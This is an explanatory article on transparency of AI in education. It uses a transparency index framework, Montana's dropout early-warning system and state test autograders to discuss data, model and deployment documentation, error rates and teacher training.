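# Data, algorithmic and implementation transparency of AI in education

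## AI systems in schools and what transparency means

In education, transparency of artificial intelligence (AI) means giving teachers, students, parents and officials information about a system in a form that helps them understand it. Schools and education authorities use AI to mark essays, pick a pupil's next exercise, predict who will drop out and draft lesson materials, but the people affected often cannot see how the software works. Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin (2022), in *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education*, sorted what developers should disclose into three requirements. Data transparency means disclosing how they collected, labelled and processed the system's data and checked them for bias. Algorithmic transparency means disclosing which model they used (the calculation that turns data into an output), why they chose it, and how they trained, tested and explained it.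 Implementation transparency, which some authors call deployment transparency, means disclosing how they tried the system with users, introduced it in schools, and monitor and correct it there.

### The main kinds of system

Tutoring software keeps a running estimate of what a student knows, called the "learner model", and uses it to decide what comes next. *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* (Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff, 2025) describes an inner loop, which gives hints and feedback on the current task, and an outer loop, which updates the learner model and plans later tasks. The estimate can be very simple. Some tutors count a concept as mastered once the student has answered three similar questions correctly in a row, as Gillani, Eynon and colleagues (2023) note in *Unpacking the "Black Box" of AI in Education*. They call this rule-based AI, meaning that people write the rule in advance.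 Other tutors use machine learning, where software learns a rule from past students' answers and uses it to predict whether this student will get a given question right. A pupil can check the three-in-a-row rule by counting but can't check the learned rule that way. Trials have mostly found that tutoring systems raise grades and test scores, but Gillani and colleagues point out that much of this research didn't separate the two designs, so it was unclear whether the machine-learning tutors, which are harder to follow, taught any better.

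An autograder marks student work automatically. Developers typically train one on essays that people have scored, so that it gives the scores a person would have given. The Texas Education Agency has used an autograder for written answers on its STAAR state tests since December 2023, and people review a quarter of the scores (Menchaca, 2026, *STAAR rescoring requests from Texas schools triple in one year*).

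Early-warning systems predict which students are at risk of failing or dropping out. The state of Montana runs one for its schools. Teachers or students see such results on a screen called a dashboard, which may show very little about how the results were produced. Course Signals, an early example from American higher education, gave students a coloured signal, with green for a high likelihood of success. According to *Contrasting Prediction Methods for Early Warning Systems at Undergraduate Level* (2016), the colour came from a prediction based on all available background information about the student and on activity in the course's online system.

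Generative tools produce new text or images on request. Teachers and researchers have used ChatGPT to write physics problems. Many such products run on a foundation model, a large general-purpose model such as GPT or Claude that another company trained, so the firm selling the tool to a school may not know what went into the model. The same models can also mark student work, with mixed results. Times Higher Education's *AI tends to mark students’ essays higher than humans* (2026) describes research in which they were an unreliable guide to student performance.

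### From records to output in Montana

Montana's early-warning system is a convenient one to follow because its arithmetic is simple and the state publishes a manual for it.

Training data are the past cases from which developers build a model. For a dropout model, these are the records of earlier students, each with a label showing whether the student dropped out. The software starts with an initial weight for each item in the record, which determines how much that item affects the prediction. It then compares its predictions with the known outcomes, adjusts the weights, and repeats the process until the predictions stop improving.

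The finished model is a set of weights and a formula for combining them. Montana uses logistic regression, a standard statistical method. It multiplies each item in a student's record by its weight, adds up the results to get a total, z, and converts z into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)). A total of 0 gives a probability of 0.5, and a total of −1.73 gives 0.15.

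To get a prediction for a current student, someone at the school uploads a spreadsheet with one row per student. The Montana Office of Public Instruction's *Montana Early Warning System Manual* lists the columns, which include the attendance rate, the numbers of A and F grades last term, recent absences, behaviour incidents and suspensions. The state adds data it already has, such as whether the student has changed schools or dropped out before. If a cell is empty, the software fills in the statewide average. So if a clerk leaves the A-grade column blank for a student who earned no As, the software treats that student as having earned an average number of them. The student's report shows the missing item in red and puts an asterisk beside the result.

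That result is a probability of dropping out. Clausen, Stoddard and Hill (2026), in *Montana Early Warning System for Dropout Prevention*, set the threshold for "at risk" at 0.15 and for "extremely at risk" at 0.35. In the manual, the upper threshold is 0.40. The two documents also seem to differ on what goes into the score. Clausen and colleagues write that the model predicts risk independently of demographics and economic disadvantage, but the manual's list of data used in the calculation includes gender and the poverty rate of the area around the school. The list also includes identifiers such as the state ID number, so some items on it may not affect the score. The state updates the model every year and the manual is undated, so both accounts may have been correct when written, but a teacher with both documents could not tell which one applied to the score on the screen.

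Nor is a probability a finding about the individual child. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards* has a clear explanation of this, written for a similar system whose scores the department withdrew in October 2023. A student with a score of 60 had data very like those of earlier students, 60% of whom graduated on time. (Wisconsin scored the chance of graduating, so a high number there was good news, whereas in Montana it is bad news.)

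Accuracy figures are just as easy to misread. Kieser and colleagues work through an invented case of 1,000 students, 50 of whom fail an exam. Their imaginary system predicts 930 outcomes correctly, which makes it 93% accurate, but it misses 20 of the 50 students who fail, and 50 of its 80 warnings are for students who pass. A program that predicted a pass for everybody would be 95% accurate but useless for identifying the students who fail. Real systems also raise false alarms. Clausen and colleagues cite a review that found that between a fifth and a third of students flagged as at risk of dropping out graduated without any intervention.

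Deployment means putting a system into use, and it includes everything people then do with the output. In Montana, school staff are the "human in the loop", meaning that they make the final decision and use the software's output only as advice. Principals largely decide how often to upload data and who sees the scores. Some built their own dashboards for counsellors and teachers, while others chose not to pass the data on. Two schools can therefore run the same model on the same kind of records and have quite different systems in practice, and a teacher at one of them may never learn that a score exists.

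### What transparency means

Researchers disagree about how much transparency should require. Rai, Pawar and Rajendran (2023), in *Ethical Challenges and Best Practices for Transparency in AIED*, collected several definitions from the literature. One defines transparency as the availability of information. Another requires developers to reveal how a system reaches its predictions in ways that the relevant parties prefer and can understand. Chaudhry and colleagues take the more demanding view. They hold that developers must make available the information, decisions and assumptions behind a system, and that sharing these must improve the recipients' understanding.

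If transparency required only that information be available, Montana could meet the standard by publishing its weights, even if no teacher could use them. An official explanation can also be public and easy to read without explaining much. Texas officials have stressed that their scoring engine, unlike generative AI such as ChatGPT, does not "learn" from one response to the next. But ChatGPT's underlying model does not retrain itself between answers either; its weights change when the company trains a new version. Parents would learn little from this comparison about how the engine scores an essay.

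On the demanding view, transparency depends on who is looking. Chaudhry and colleagues point out that a development process that is transparent to an AI practitioner may be a complete black box to a teacher, who sees the output but cannot follow the workings. A statistician who has Montana's weights can recompute any student's score by hand. Kieser and colleagues call this simulatability, a term they borrow from the computer scientist Zachary Lipton. A counsellor who sees only a dark red box with a percentage beneath it cannot recompute the score, although the calculation is the same.

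With large language models, even the engineer may be in the same position as the counsellor, because the models have billions of weights and nobody can trace an output through them by hand. In *The black box of AI assessment*, Christodoulou and Wheadon (2026) ask what the AI is doing when it judges writing. Both were senior staff at No More Marking, a company that had been using AI judges in its own school assessments for a year.

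It is hard to verify that a company has met the demanding definition. The company can prove that it published a document, but it cannot easily prove that a head teacher understood it. Chaudhry and colleagues concede that users also have no easy way to find out whether a company has held something back.

Explainability, interpretability and accountability often appear alongside transparency. Explainability is a system's ability to give reasons for a particular output. Montana's student report partly does this by listing risk factors, such as attendance and grades, next to the score. Interpretability, as Chaudhry and colleagues use it, is whether the people involved understand those reasons and their limits, for example whether the counsellor knows that some of the figures may be statewide averages. Accountability means that an identifiable person or body must answer for the result and correct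 it if it is wrong.

*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that is now under revision, distinguishes transparency, explainability and interpretability by the question each one answers. Transparency answers "what happened", explainability "how" and interpretability "why". The guidance treats transparency as a precondition of accountability, but warns that a transparent system is not necessarily accurate or fair. Other writers use the terms more loosely. Kieser and colleagues added footnotes to their chapter after publication because they had used a definition of interpretability for explainability and had misreported how Lipton arranges the terms.

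### Why education raises the stakes

Pupils rarely choose the systems that assess them. District officials decide whether a Montana school adopts the early-warning system, and a state agency decides how Texas marks its tests. *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* distinguishes systems whose advice a user can decline, such as spam filters, from those that directly affect a person's life and sometimes leave no choice but to comply, such as systems used in hiring and lending. State test scoring seems to belong in the second group, because pupils cannot choose a different examiner.

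Chaudhry and colleagues warn that an AI system's mistakes can go unnoticed unless a teacher or student raises them with someone in authority. In Massachusetts in 2025, a technical fault led an AI system to mis-score about 1,400 of 750,000 state test essays. A person also scored 10% of the essays as a check, but *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025) reports that a teacher at an elementary school in Lowell noticed that some scores did not fit her students' essays. The state learned of the problem during the period it allows districts for reporting errors. One essay had received zero out of seven, and a district official who reread it gave it a six. The teacher could catch the errors because she had both the essays and the scores and knew what good work looked like. A teacher cannot check a student's predicted dropout probability this way when it first appears,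 because the outcome is years away.

People also have to know that they can object. In Texas, requests to rescore written answers on the reading tests rose from 2,758 in spring 2024 to 64,489 in spring 2026, and the state raised more than 13,300 scores after the 2026 reviews. The director of a Texas school-accountability centre told Menchaca that districts had become more aware of the automated scoring and the review process. Human graders had given 42% of the scores that the state raised, so scrutiny of the automated scoring also uncovered many human errors.

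## The three requirements and what developers must document for each

The teacher in Lowell could check her students' scores because she had their essays. A school that wants to know whose essays an autograder learned from, or how often it makes mistakes, needs the developers to have kept records. The Transparency Index, a checklist that Chaudhry, Cukurova and Luckin published in 2022, lists the records a company should keep when it builds AI for education.

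### Where the checklist came from

Chaudhry and colleagues followed the usual order of development, in which developers process data, choose and train a model, then put it into use and keep improving it. For these stages they adopted documentation that AI researchers outside education had already proposed, using datasheets for the data, model cards for the model and FactSheets for the finished product. They then used all three while building an AI tool for a training organisation, and added questions where the general-purpose documents left gaps. Interviews with educators, school technology specialists and AI practitioners led to further changes. Much of the adaptation to education therefore rests on a single project for a client that was not a school.

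*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) borrows its idea from electronics, where every component comes with a sheet listing its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A datasheet for a dataset answers seven groups of questions: why the creators made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected it, how they cleaned and labelled it, what people should use it for, how they distribute it and how they maintain it. The creators should read all the questions before they collect any data, so that they can still change their plans. If the data are a sample, they must explain how they checked that it represents the larger group. They must also describe any preprocessing, including how they handled missing values. Montana, for example, would document its practice of filling an empty cell with the statewide average.

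Gebru and colleagues worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers and did not intend them as a checklist. They also opposed automating the work, because they wanted creators to think about what they were doing. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) instead proposes automated quality metrics, with a template that requires "true" or "false" for each possible use of a dataset, plus a reason and a pointer to the supporting passage. Automation makes it practical to compare many datasets, but it removes the reflection the questions were meant to prompt. Gebru and colleagues also accept that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains.

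Model cards are one- or two-page records that accompany a trained model. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposes that they cover the model's type and version, its intended and unsuitable uses, and the data behind it. The core of the card is a set of error rates for separate groups of people, including groups defined by a combination such as age and sex. The paper's sample card for a program that detects smiles in photographs shows that when the program labelled an older man as smiling, it was wrong much more often than it was for other groups. A single error rate for all faces would have hidden this. Another sample card compares two versions of a program that rates how toxic an online comment is. The first version performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later one treated such terms more evenly, so a card for the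 first version would have been inaccurate for the second.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) proposed documenting the whole service a customer uses, because one service can combine several models trained on several datasets, and components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. The IBM team modeled the FactSheet on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer states that its own product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. Suppliers could add new test results to a FactSheet but not delete old ones, and any change to the service would require a new version.

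Each stage has its own document, but the documents overlap. A FactSheet includes questions about training data, bias checks and algorithms, and a model card describes the data as well as the model. A company that completes all three will answer some questions more than once, and its answers may conflict. Montana's two documents, for example, give different thresholds for "extremely at risk".

### Data transparency

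Before collecting any data, developers should decide how much authority people will keep. Chaudhry and colleagues describe a human "in the loop", who makes the final decision, and a human "on the loop", who reviews the system's decisions before they take effect. When the human is "out of the loop", the system decides alone. The choice affects how much transparency the system needs.

For data transparency, developers first record how and where they obtained the data, whether everyone consented, and which sensitive variables, such as gender or race, they collected. They list their assumptions, say how many they tested, and state whether the labels are "ground truths" or human judgements. A dropout record is a ground truth because the student either left school or didn't, whereas an essay score is a marker's judgement. An autograder trained on such scores can reproduce the marker's prejudices.

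More data will not necessarily fix that. *A Framework for Understanding Unintended Consequences of Machine Learning* (Suresh and Guttag, 2019) describes a hypothetical engineer whose smile detector misses more women's smiles than men's. She adds pictures of women and the detector improves. Her colleague's program for predicting which job candidates are suitable seldom picks women. He adds more records of women, but nothing changes, because his labels are other people's ratings of the candidates rather than their actual ability. A company whose markers had underrated some pupils would have the same problem if it bought more essays scored by those markers.

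The processing questions cover storage and security, the tools the developers used, the weaknesses of those tools, and how the developers handled sensitive variables. Developers must also say how they normalised the data, which usually means putting different measurements on a common scale. For the analysis, they report the patterns and correlations they found and whether they confirmed them with "domain experts", who in education would often be teachers. A teacher might recognise that a cluster of absences came from a flu outbreak rather than from students losing interest.

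Developers then say which of six biases they found. The definitions below follow the index, with examples from schools:

- **Historical bias** comes from society and appears even in accurate data. If poorer students dropped out more often in the past, a model may learn to expect it.
- **Representation bias** means that the sample does not match the real population. Kieser and colleagues give the example of a tool for all high-school students that developers train only on final-year students.
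- **Measurement bias** arises when developers choose or calculate the wrong measure. In another of Kieser and colleagues' examples, the final answers to physics problems are a poor measure of problem-solving, because much of the skill lies in the working.
- **Aggregation bias** arises when one model serves groups that need different treatment, such as native speakers and pupils who are still learning the language of the test.
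- **Evaluation bias** means that the test data do not represent the people the system is for.
- **Deployment bias** is a mismatch between the problem the developers built the tool to solve and its actual use. A school might take a dropout score meant for offering help and use it to decide who may join an advanced class.

Developers must also say what they did to reduce these biases and whether they briefed the domain experts on the possible effects. The last data question, whether they prepared a datasheet, needs only a yes or no, although datasheets are designed to avoid such answers. Several other items, such as whether the developers did a statistical analysis, also need only a yes or no, so a company could answer "yes" to all of them and disclose very little.

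### Algorithmic transparency

Developers name the model, explain why they chose it, list its common strengths and weaknesses, and say whether they tried others. They also say whether they considered transparency when choosing. Kieser and colleagues point out that complex models generally predict better than simple ones but are harder to explain, so a slightly less accurate model may sometimes be the better choice.

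Developers must say whether the model does regression, which predicts a number, or classification, which predicts a category. Chaudhry and colleagues add that people consider classification less risky for bias because it predicts a range instead of an exact value. This view seems mistaken. Montana's system calculates a probability and then sorts students into categories, so students at 0.14 and 0.16 get different labels even if their records are almost identical. A counsellor who saw only the labels would not know how close the two students were.

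The questions about explanation tools are more useful. These tools give reasons for a prediction after the model has made it. Kieser and colleagues describe two methods. A tool can fit a simpler model to cases close to the one in question and take the reasons from that model, or it can change the inputs and measure how much the output changes. It might show, for example, that low attendance contributed most to a student's warning. Developers must say which tools they use, what weaknesses the tools have, and whether they trained the human in the loop to understand the limits of the explanations. If the system acts without a human, they must say what else they did about those limits.

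The training matters because an explanation can be easy to read and still mislead. Lipton (2016) notes in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* that explanations of this kind often do not show precisely how a model works. Even the weights of a simple model can mislead. In Lipton's example, vaccination can appear to raise or lower the risk of flu depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. The same problem could arise with after-school tutoring in a model that predicts dropout. If schools send struggling students to tutoring, the model may list tutoring as a risk factor, and a counsellor who mistook that for a cause might advise a student to stop going.

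For training, developers list the software libraries they used and the hyperparameters, which are settings they choose before training begins. They also give the percentages of data they used for training and for testing, and say whether the two sets are similar. Developers usually split one pool of data at random, so the sets will tend to resemble each other even if they don't resemble the school's own students. Suresh and Guttag call the people in the developers' data the "development population" and the people who encounter the system after its release the "use population".

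Finally, developers explain how they audited the model. They might use counterfactuals, for example changing only a student's recorded gender to see whether the prediction changes. They also say whether they tested the model on data about sensitive groups. They then say whether they prepared a model card and a document listing the exact contexts in which people can use the model. None of the algorithmic questions is directly about error rates, so a school would have to find those on the model card.

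### Implementation transparency

For implementation transparency, developers first document whether they tested an early version with likely users, whether the domain experts were satisfied, what they improved afterwards and whether they will share the test results with prospective customers. They also document whether the screen shows users that part of the system is unfinished or biased against particular groups.

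Developers then describe how they will monitor the system in use and say whether they have written a "Models Validation Report" on its performance with focus groups or its first few users. If the results fell short of expectations, which the company sets itself, they must say what they changed and whether they repeated the process until the results were good enough.

Developers must say whether they have identified a performance level below which the system needs attention or human intervention, and a level below which it should stop working. These are among the most practical items on the list, but Chaudhry and colleagues do not specify what developers should measure or who in a school could switch the system off. The remaining items cover how often the company will release improved models, whether it has registrations or endorsements from regulators or other outside bodies, and whether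 it has prepared a FactSheet.

Arnold and colleagues' FactSheet would fill some of the gaps. It includes questions on drift, the loss of accuracy that can follow when the people or conditions change after training. Suppliers state how they test for drift, whether customers can compare their own data with the training data, and whether the service alerts users when the two differ.

### An early-warning system in a second school

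Kieser and colleagues' imaginary early-warning system shows what each requirement contributes. In a test on 1,000 students, it was 93% accurate, but most of its warnings were wrong. Sensitivity and precision describe the system better than accuracy does. Its sensitivity, the share of failing students it flagged, was 60% (30 out of 50). Its precision, the share of warnings that were correct, was 37.5% (30 out of 80).

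Suppose a second school buys the system, and only 2% of its students fail instead of 5%. If the error rates stay the same, the system still flags 60% of the students who fail and about 5.3% (50 out of 950) of those who pass. Among 1,000 students at this school, it flags 12 of the 20 who fail and about 52 of the 980 who pass. Only 12 of its roughly 64 warnings are correct, a precision of about 19%.

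| Per 1,000 students | Original test (5% fail) | Second school (2% fail) |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fail, with a warning | 30 | 12 |
| Fail, no warning | 20 | 8 |
| Pass, with a warning | 50 | about 52 |
| Pass, no warning | 900 | about 928 |
| Accuracy | 93% | about 94% |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 60% |
| Precision | 37.5% | about 19% |

The same calculation works for any school. If p is the share of students who fail, s the sensitivity and f the share of passing students whom the system wrongly flags, then:

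precision = (s × p) / (s × p + f × (1 − p))

The second school has far fewer failing students to find, but almost as many passing students who might receive a false alarm. Accuracy rises slightly because passing students are easier to classify and make up a larger share of the school. The vendor could truthfully say that the system was more accurate there than in its original test, even though about four in five warnings would be wrong.

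With data transparency, the second school would know who the original 1,000 students were, how many of them failed and how the developers defined failure. It could then see that its own students were different. With algorithmic transparency, it would know which model the developers used, what probability triggers a warning and, from the model card, how often the model makes each kind of error. The school could use those figures and its own past exam results to work out the 19% before buying anything.

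That calculation still depends on the error rates staying the same, which no record from before the purchase can confirm. If students at the second school tend to fail because of illness, while those in the training data failed because of weak mathematics, the system might find far fewer than 60% of them. The school would learn this only by using the system and comparing its warnings with the exam results. Implementation transparency therefore requires a record of how many students received warnings, how many of them failed, and how many failed without a warning.

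It also has to include what the staff did. Suppose teachers tutor the 12 students whom the system correctly flagged, and half of them pass as a result. Only 6 of the 64 flagged students fail, so the measured precision drops to about 9%, even though the warnings led to tutoring that helped. Lipton describes a similar problem in medicine. A model rated pneumonia patients as at lower risk of death if they also had asthma, because doctors had treated those patients more aggressively. If a hospital had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, patients with asthma would have received less of the treatment that had made them appear low-risk.

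A report on the first few users would include too few failing students to estimate the sensitivity. In a trial class of 30 at the second school, the expected number of failing students is 0.6, and more than half of such classes would have none. The school would need results from hundreds of students, perhaps over several years.

Whether the system meets its performance floor depends heavily on which measure the developers choose. With a floor of 90% accuracy, the system would keep running at the second school, but with a floor of 30% precision it would have to stop. Kieser and colleagues argue that to find students at risk, developers should select a model for its sensitivity rather than its accuracy, although they also warn against optimising any single measure. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritised and why. The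 right balance also depends on what a warning leads to. A false alarm does little harm if it results in a friendly conversation, but more if a student has to give up a favourite class for extra mathematics.

### Where the boundaries run

The index sometimes mixes what developers can know in advance with what happens in schools. It places deployment bias under data transparency, but this bias arises when people use the finished system for a purpose other than the intended one, so nobody can find it by analysing training data. The six biases match Suresh and Guttag's list in name and order, though the index does not cite their paper. Suresh and Guttag, however, spread the biases over the whole life of a system. Aggregation bias arises while developers build the model, evaluation bias while they test it, and deployment bias after its release. *Bias in Automated Speaker Recognition* (2022) describes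 a later version of their framework with seven biases, of which only historical, representation and measurement bias arise during the creation of the data.

In the index, the question after the six biases is what steps the developers took to mitigate them "in the data", but better data would not fix all of them. A school that uses a dropout score to keep students out of an advanced class, for example, needs to change its policy. Suresh and Guttag object to the phrase "biased data" because it covers too many different problems to help anyone find solutions. Training staff to understand the limits of explanations also seems out of place under algorithmic transparency, because it is part of introducing a system in a school. The headings are a reasonable guide to when developers should write things down, but they do not divide the facts into three separate sets.

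In their literature review, Chaudhry and colleagues summarise an earlier scheme that divides the development of an AI tool differently, into goal setting, coding and implementation. Data and model work would both fall under coding, while goal setting is a separate stage. The index has no heading for goals, and its numbered questions begin with data collection. Yet somebody has to decide how many false alarms are acceptable for each failing student the system finds, and that is a judgement about the school's priorities. Datasheets, model cards and FactSheets all include questions about purpose or intended use, so a company that completed them would cover part of the goal-setting stage. But the checklist has no question about who chose the goal or whether teachers agreed with it.

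"Algorithmic transparency" also has a narrower meaning in computer science. Lipton uses it to mean understanding the learning method itself. He distinguishes it from simulatability, where a person can work through the whole calculation, and decomposability, where each input, weight and step has an intuitive meaning. For linear models, which include Montana's logistic regression, mathematicians can prove that training will reach a single solution. Lipton wrote in 2016 that nobody could guarantee in advance that the training methods for deep neural networks would work on a new problem. His definition doesn't depend on disclosure. A company could meet it without publishing anything, and answering every question in the index about a neural network would not be enough to meet it.

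The meaning has since shifted again. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) keeps Lipton's three terms but applies "algorithmic transparency" to models whose calculation can be fully examined from input to output. If a vendor tells a school that its product is algorithmically transparent, the school would have to ask whether this means that the vendor has disclosed its choice of model, that the training method has known mathematical properties, or that an expert can follow the whole calculation.

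Rai and colleagues' broader criticism is that the index, though robust and new, is "mainly technical". They contrast it with the "socio-technical" approach of the researcher Farrow, who wants the ethics of educational AI to cover teaching, law and policy as well as software. The checklist partly supports this criticism. It includes questions about Python libraries and hyperparameters, but none about whether a tool improves learning or how a student can appeal against its decisions. The FactSheet does include a question about redress. In a sample that Arnold and colleagues wrote for a fictitious fingerprint service, the supplier admits that the service works less well for children and manual workers, and that these users have no means of redress.

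A socio-technical account of the early-warning system would also cover what a school can do for the students the system flags. If no tutors or counsellors are available, a well-documented warning may not help anyone. Still, the checklist includes consent, teacher involvement and staff training, so it is not purely technical.

Despite its name, the index does not produce an overall score. Developers rate the involvement of domain experts in data collection from 1 to 10, but Chaudhry and colleagues leave a scoring system to future work. *AI Data Development* (2025) offers one possible model, a scorecard for datasheets that gives 1 point for a clearly stated purpose, 0 for a vague one and −1 for none. Scores like these would make products easier to compare, but a clearly stated bad purpose would earn the same point as a good one. Adding up points across the three requirements would also let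 a vendor make up for having no monitoring with excellent data records. The second school needed results that no data record contained, so such records could not have replaced monitoring there. A scoring system would therefore need a minimum score for each requirement.

### Trade secrets

Chaudhry and colleagues discuss the objection that full transparency, such as publishing a product's code, would reveal what makes a company competitive and so discourage innovation. They also acknowledge that too much information can overwhelm teachers and make the relevant parts harder to find.

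They reply that documenting a system and publishing the documents are separate duties. A company should take every step in the index and record it, but it need not give every record to every user. They compare this with a car's autopilot. Drivers may not care how the software recognises a road sign, but they need to know when not to trust it, for example in heavy rain. The manufacturer should still document its work in full. Likewise, an education company could give teachers the information most relevant to them and make the rest available over time or on request.

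This deals well with overload but less convincingly with secrecy. Chaudhry and colleagues expect part of the benefit to come from developers double-checking their work because they believe they will have to share their decisions. Developers have less reason to do so if the records never leave the company. Private records also fall short of the paper's own definition of transparency, under which sharing information must improve people's understanding. They may lead to a better product, but a school that cannot see them learns nothing from them and cannot tell whether they exist.

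Much of what a school needs is not a trade secret. The second school needed to know who was in the original test, how many of them failed, what probability triggers a warning and how often the system makes each kind of error. A competitor could not rebuild the model from this information. Mitchell and colleagues do not require companies to reveal proprietary training techniques, and where the training data are confidential, they ask only for basic details, such as how the data divide between groups. Similarly, Arnold and colleagues say that a supplier that keeps its algorithm secret should still be able to name the algorithm's general class and provide sample outputs with explanations.

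However, Arnold and colleagues allow suppliers to answer FactSheet questions with "Proprietary". In the fingerprint sample, the supplier gives only that answer when asked how it tests and monitors the service for drift. A company could therefore truthfully tell a school that it had prepared a FactSheet while withholding the one kind of information that data and model records cannot replace.

Another justification for some secrecy is that people may exploit what they learn. Lipton points out that borrowers can improve their credit scores by asking for higher credit limits, without becoming better able to repay. Students who knew that an autograder rewarded length could pad their essays. This is a reason to keep some scoring details from students before a test, but it does not justify hiding error rates or monitoring results from schools.

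Outside inspectors could examine material that a company does not want to publish. Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card is only as reliable as the person who writes it, and suggest adding third-party audits. Arnold and colleagues wanted FactSheets to be voluntary at first and thought independent certification might follow for the highest-stakes uses and some public-sector uses. They cite the precedent of children's toys in the United States, where the manufacturer's own declaration is not enough and an approved laboratory must test the product.

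## What teachers need to know and what schools ask for

With a model card and its own exam results, a school could work out that four in five of a system's warnings would be wrong there. But someone at the school would have to know that model cards exist, ask for one and do the arithmetic. *A Transparency Index Framework for AI in Education* allows for this by dividing the people involved with a system into three tiers by technical knowledge and listing what each group must know before the system counts as transparent to them. Chaudhry and colleagues also interviewed 18 people, most of whom worked in schools, and found that almost none had discussed AI transparency before.

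### The three tiers

Tier 1 consists of AI researchers and practitioners. They need to know which model, hyperparameters and software packages the developers used, how the developers chose the hyperparameters and processed the data, and what the final weights are. They also need to know about techniques such as cross-validation, in which developers train a model several times, each time holding back a different part of the data for testing.

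Tier 2 covers ed-tech experts, such as the people who run a school's digital strategy. They need everything in Tier 1, plus accuracy figures, the make-up of the data by gender, race and religion, a datasheet, a model card, and the names of any outside services in the product, such as Google Translate. The system must show which factors counted most in a prediction. It must also have a human in the loop who understands these explanations, and the experts must know how technically capable that person is. Oddly, Tier 1 doesn't list accuracy figures, so going by the list alone, a system could count as transparent to AI researchers without showing them how often it is wrong.

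Tier 3 consists of educators and parents, who need everything in the first two tiers and more. The company must have tested the system with sample users and acted on the findings. Explanations must be in plain sentences. When the system makes a prediction about someone from an under-represented group, the screen must show what the training data lack about that group. The company must also disclose the carbon footprint of training and the weaknesses of any outside services. Chaudhry and colleagues give the example of Google Translate, which could not correctly translate Oromo, a language spoken in Ethiopia.

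The other Tier 3 requirements concern the human in the loop, who in a school is often a teacher or counsellor. This person takes full responsibility for the final decision. They must understand the weaknesses of the training data, know when to rely on the system and when to avoid it, and be able to explain to others how it works. They must also have attended a training session on how to use the system, its weaknesses and where it can go wrong.

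A counsellor in Montana would therefore need to know that the early-warning model was trained on data from earlier students, who may have differed from current ones. The counsellor should also be wary of scores that rely on statewide averages, and be able to explain to a parent what a score of 0.15 means.

A company cannot meet these requirements by publishing documents. It can design a training session, but it can't make a school hold one or give the counsellor time to attend. Some systems would fail Tier 3 however much their owners disclosed. In Texas, for example, people review only a quarter of the automated test scores, so no person makes the final decision on most answers.

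Tier 3 is also a problem for generative tools, because each tier includes the ones before it. A firm that builds a lesson planner on another company's closed foundation model does not have the model's weights, so it cannot disclose them. Under a literal reading of the tiers, this planner can never be transparent to a teacher, even if the firm trains every teacher who uses it.

### The 18 interviews

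Chaudhry and colleagues approached 40 people in the United Kingdom, and 18 took part: nine educators (teachers, principals and other school leaders), five ed-tech experts and four AI practitioners. They interviewed ten, revised the framework, and then interviewed the other eight.

The ethics of transparency in AI products was relatively new to 17 of the 18 participants. Seven of the nine educators already used ed-tech or AI products in their schools, but none of the nine had discussed AI ethics or what documentation to expect from a company. The ed-tech experts assumed that the General Data Protection Regulation, the European data-protection law, would deal with any problems. Chaudhry and colleagues thought this unwise, because there were no clear rules on bias or malfunction in AI systems and a government might act only after the damage was done.

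The practitioners said they put little effort into transparency because their clients, the schools, did not ask for it. All four tried to make their models explainable, mainly with after-the-fact explanation tools, but they were not concerned with whether users understood the explanations, which the index calls interpretability.

One practitioner did remember teachers who had noticed something strange and asked why the tool had made a particular decision about a particular student. The teacher in Lowell also began with something strange, scores that did not fit the essays. This suggests that teachers may want transparency more than the practitioners thought, but about one result at a time. Teachers would not find that answer in a datasheet. A company would need someone who could look up the student's case and explain it.

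All three groups said the framework was useful, but this is weak evidence. The interviewers told educators the framework's general purpose and a few details, showed them what it would reveal about a product, and asked whether they would find that useful, which few people would deny. The practitioners, who had the most technical knowledge, saw the whole framework and made the most suggestions, such as adding a short summary of each type of bias. The researchers accepted most of these suggestions, so the practitioners had the greatest influence on the framework, even though it is partly for people with little technical knowledge. One educator called the Tier 3 material "too esoteric", and another asked for simpler language. The researchers then prepared a separate version for schools that defined the technical terms, but did not report testing whether teachers understood it.

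Interviews with eighteen volunteers cannot show how common these findings are. The 22 people who did not take part may have been less interested in the subject or busier, and four practitioners cannot represent an industry. Chaudhry and colleagues warn that the framework might work less well in Asia or North America, where data rules and school cultures differ. The interviews also took place before ChatGPT came out, so the finding that the subject was new to people is probably out of date.

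Interviews can show how a problem arises. Here, schools did not know what to ask for, so companies prepared no answers, and without answers schools had little chance of learning what to ask. This explanation plausibly applies well beyond the 18 people interviewed, and it gives a reason to doubt that customer demand alone will produce transparency.

### Training since then

Teachers are now far more familiar with AI. In the United States, 85% of teachers used it in the 2024–25 school year, according to *Rising Use of AI in Schools Comes With Big Downsides for Students* (Vilcarino and Langreo, 2025).

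The largest survey of teachers' training is the Teaching and Learning International Survey (TALIS), which the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) ran in 2024. It covered about 280,000 lower secondary teachers in 55 education systems (Schleicher, 2025, *TALIS 2024 Insights and Interpretations*). On average across the OECD, 38% of teachers had taken part in training on AI, ranging from 9% in France to 76% in Singapore (OECD, 2025). 29% said they needed more of it, a higher share than for any other training topic in the survey.

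More American teachers are receiving AI training, according to Heubeck's *More Schools Are Providing AI Training for Teachers. Is It Any Good?* (2026). The share who told the EdWeek Research Center that they had received none fell from almost 60% in October 2024 to 50% in autumn 2025 and 42% the following winter. Only 9% described their training as ongoing. In Ipsos' *NPR Education and AI Survey* (2026), which questioned 545 teachers in spring 2026, 44% said their school provided AI training. The two results need not conflict, because the surveys asked different questions. A teacher who had attended one session anywhere could count as trained in the first survey, while the second asked what the school offered.

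Access to training also depends on money. K-12 Dive reports that in autumn 2024, 67% of low-poverty districts had trained teachers on AI, compared with 39% of high-poverty ones. The figures come from RAND, a research organisation that surveyed about 300 districts that year, according to Education Week (2025).

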